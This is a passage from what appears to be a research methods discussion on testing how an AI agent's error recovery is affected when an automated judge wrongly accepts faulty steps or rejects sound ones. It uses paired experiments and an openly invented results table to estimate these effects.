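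The two copies should differ only in the score and the reason given for it. The software should deliver the feedback in the same way to both, because the method of delivery affected recovery in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. A third copy with no score would show whether the true score helps, the false score hurts, or both. Researchers should use the environment's state to check whether the agent has recovered, because another judge could make the same mistake as the first.

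False acceptance and false rejection need separate tests because the first starts from faulty work and the second from sound work. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) separates them when it analyzes loops that check and repair an agent's plan, where a repair can fix a faulty plan or damage a sound one.

In the test of false acceptance, every pair begins with a faulty step. In one copy the agent sees the true score, which rejects the step, and in the other it sees a false score, which accepts it. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the agent recovers within three steps in 70 copies with the true score and 45 with the false one. Three steps is a reasonable first limit because the median recovery in ReInBench's desktop tasks took two, but researchers should also report results for longer limits. The table uses invented numbers to show one way the pairs could produce these totals.

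| | Recovers after false acceptance | Does not recover after false acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers after true rejection | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Does not recover after true rejection | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The false acceptance lowers the recovery rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 35. It prevents recovery in 30 pairs, while in 5 others the agent recovers only after the false score. The same totals could come from 25 prevented recoveries and no extra ones, or from 55 prevented and 30 extra, so researchers would need to publish the paired counts as well as the average, as with rescues and harms.

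When a judge controls stopping, a false acceptance can end the run. A test of such judges should count this as a failure to recover, because the false score caused the run to end. A test of judges that only give feedback should let the agent continue after a false acceptance.

In the test of false rejection, every pair begins with a sound step, so the agent has no error to remove at first. The test measures whether the work is sound three steps later, either because the agent left it alone or because it repaired any damage. If the work is sound in 96 of 100 copies after a true acceptance and in 81 of 100 after a false rejection, the false rejection lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. Recovery time applies only to copies where the agent damaged the work, so researchers should report it separately for those copies.

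One could then combine these results with a judge's error rates. The invented judge in the first section accepted 14 faulty steps and rejected 16 sound ones. If each error had the average effect from these tests, the false acceptances would prevent about 3.5 recoveries within three steps (14 × 0.25), and the false rejections would leave about 2.4 additional sound steps damaged (16 × 0.15).

This calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes on steps like those in the tests. A judge is probably more likely to miss subtle faults, and the agent may miss them for the same reason. Researchers could account for this by choosing steps where a real judge gave a false score, then keeping that score in one copy and correcting it in the other.
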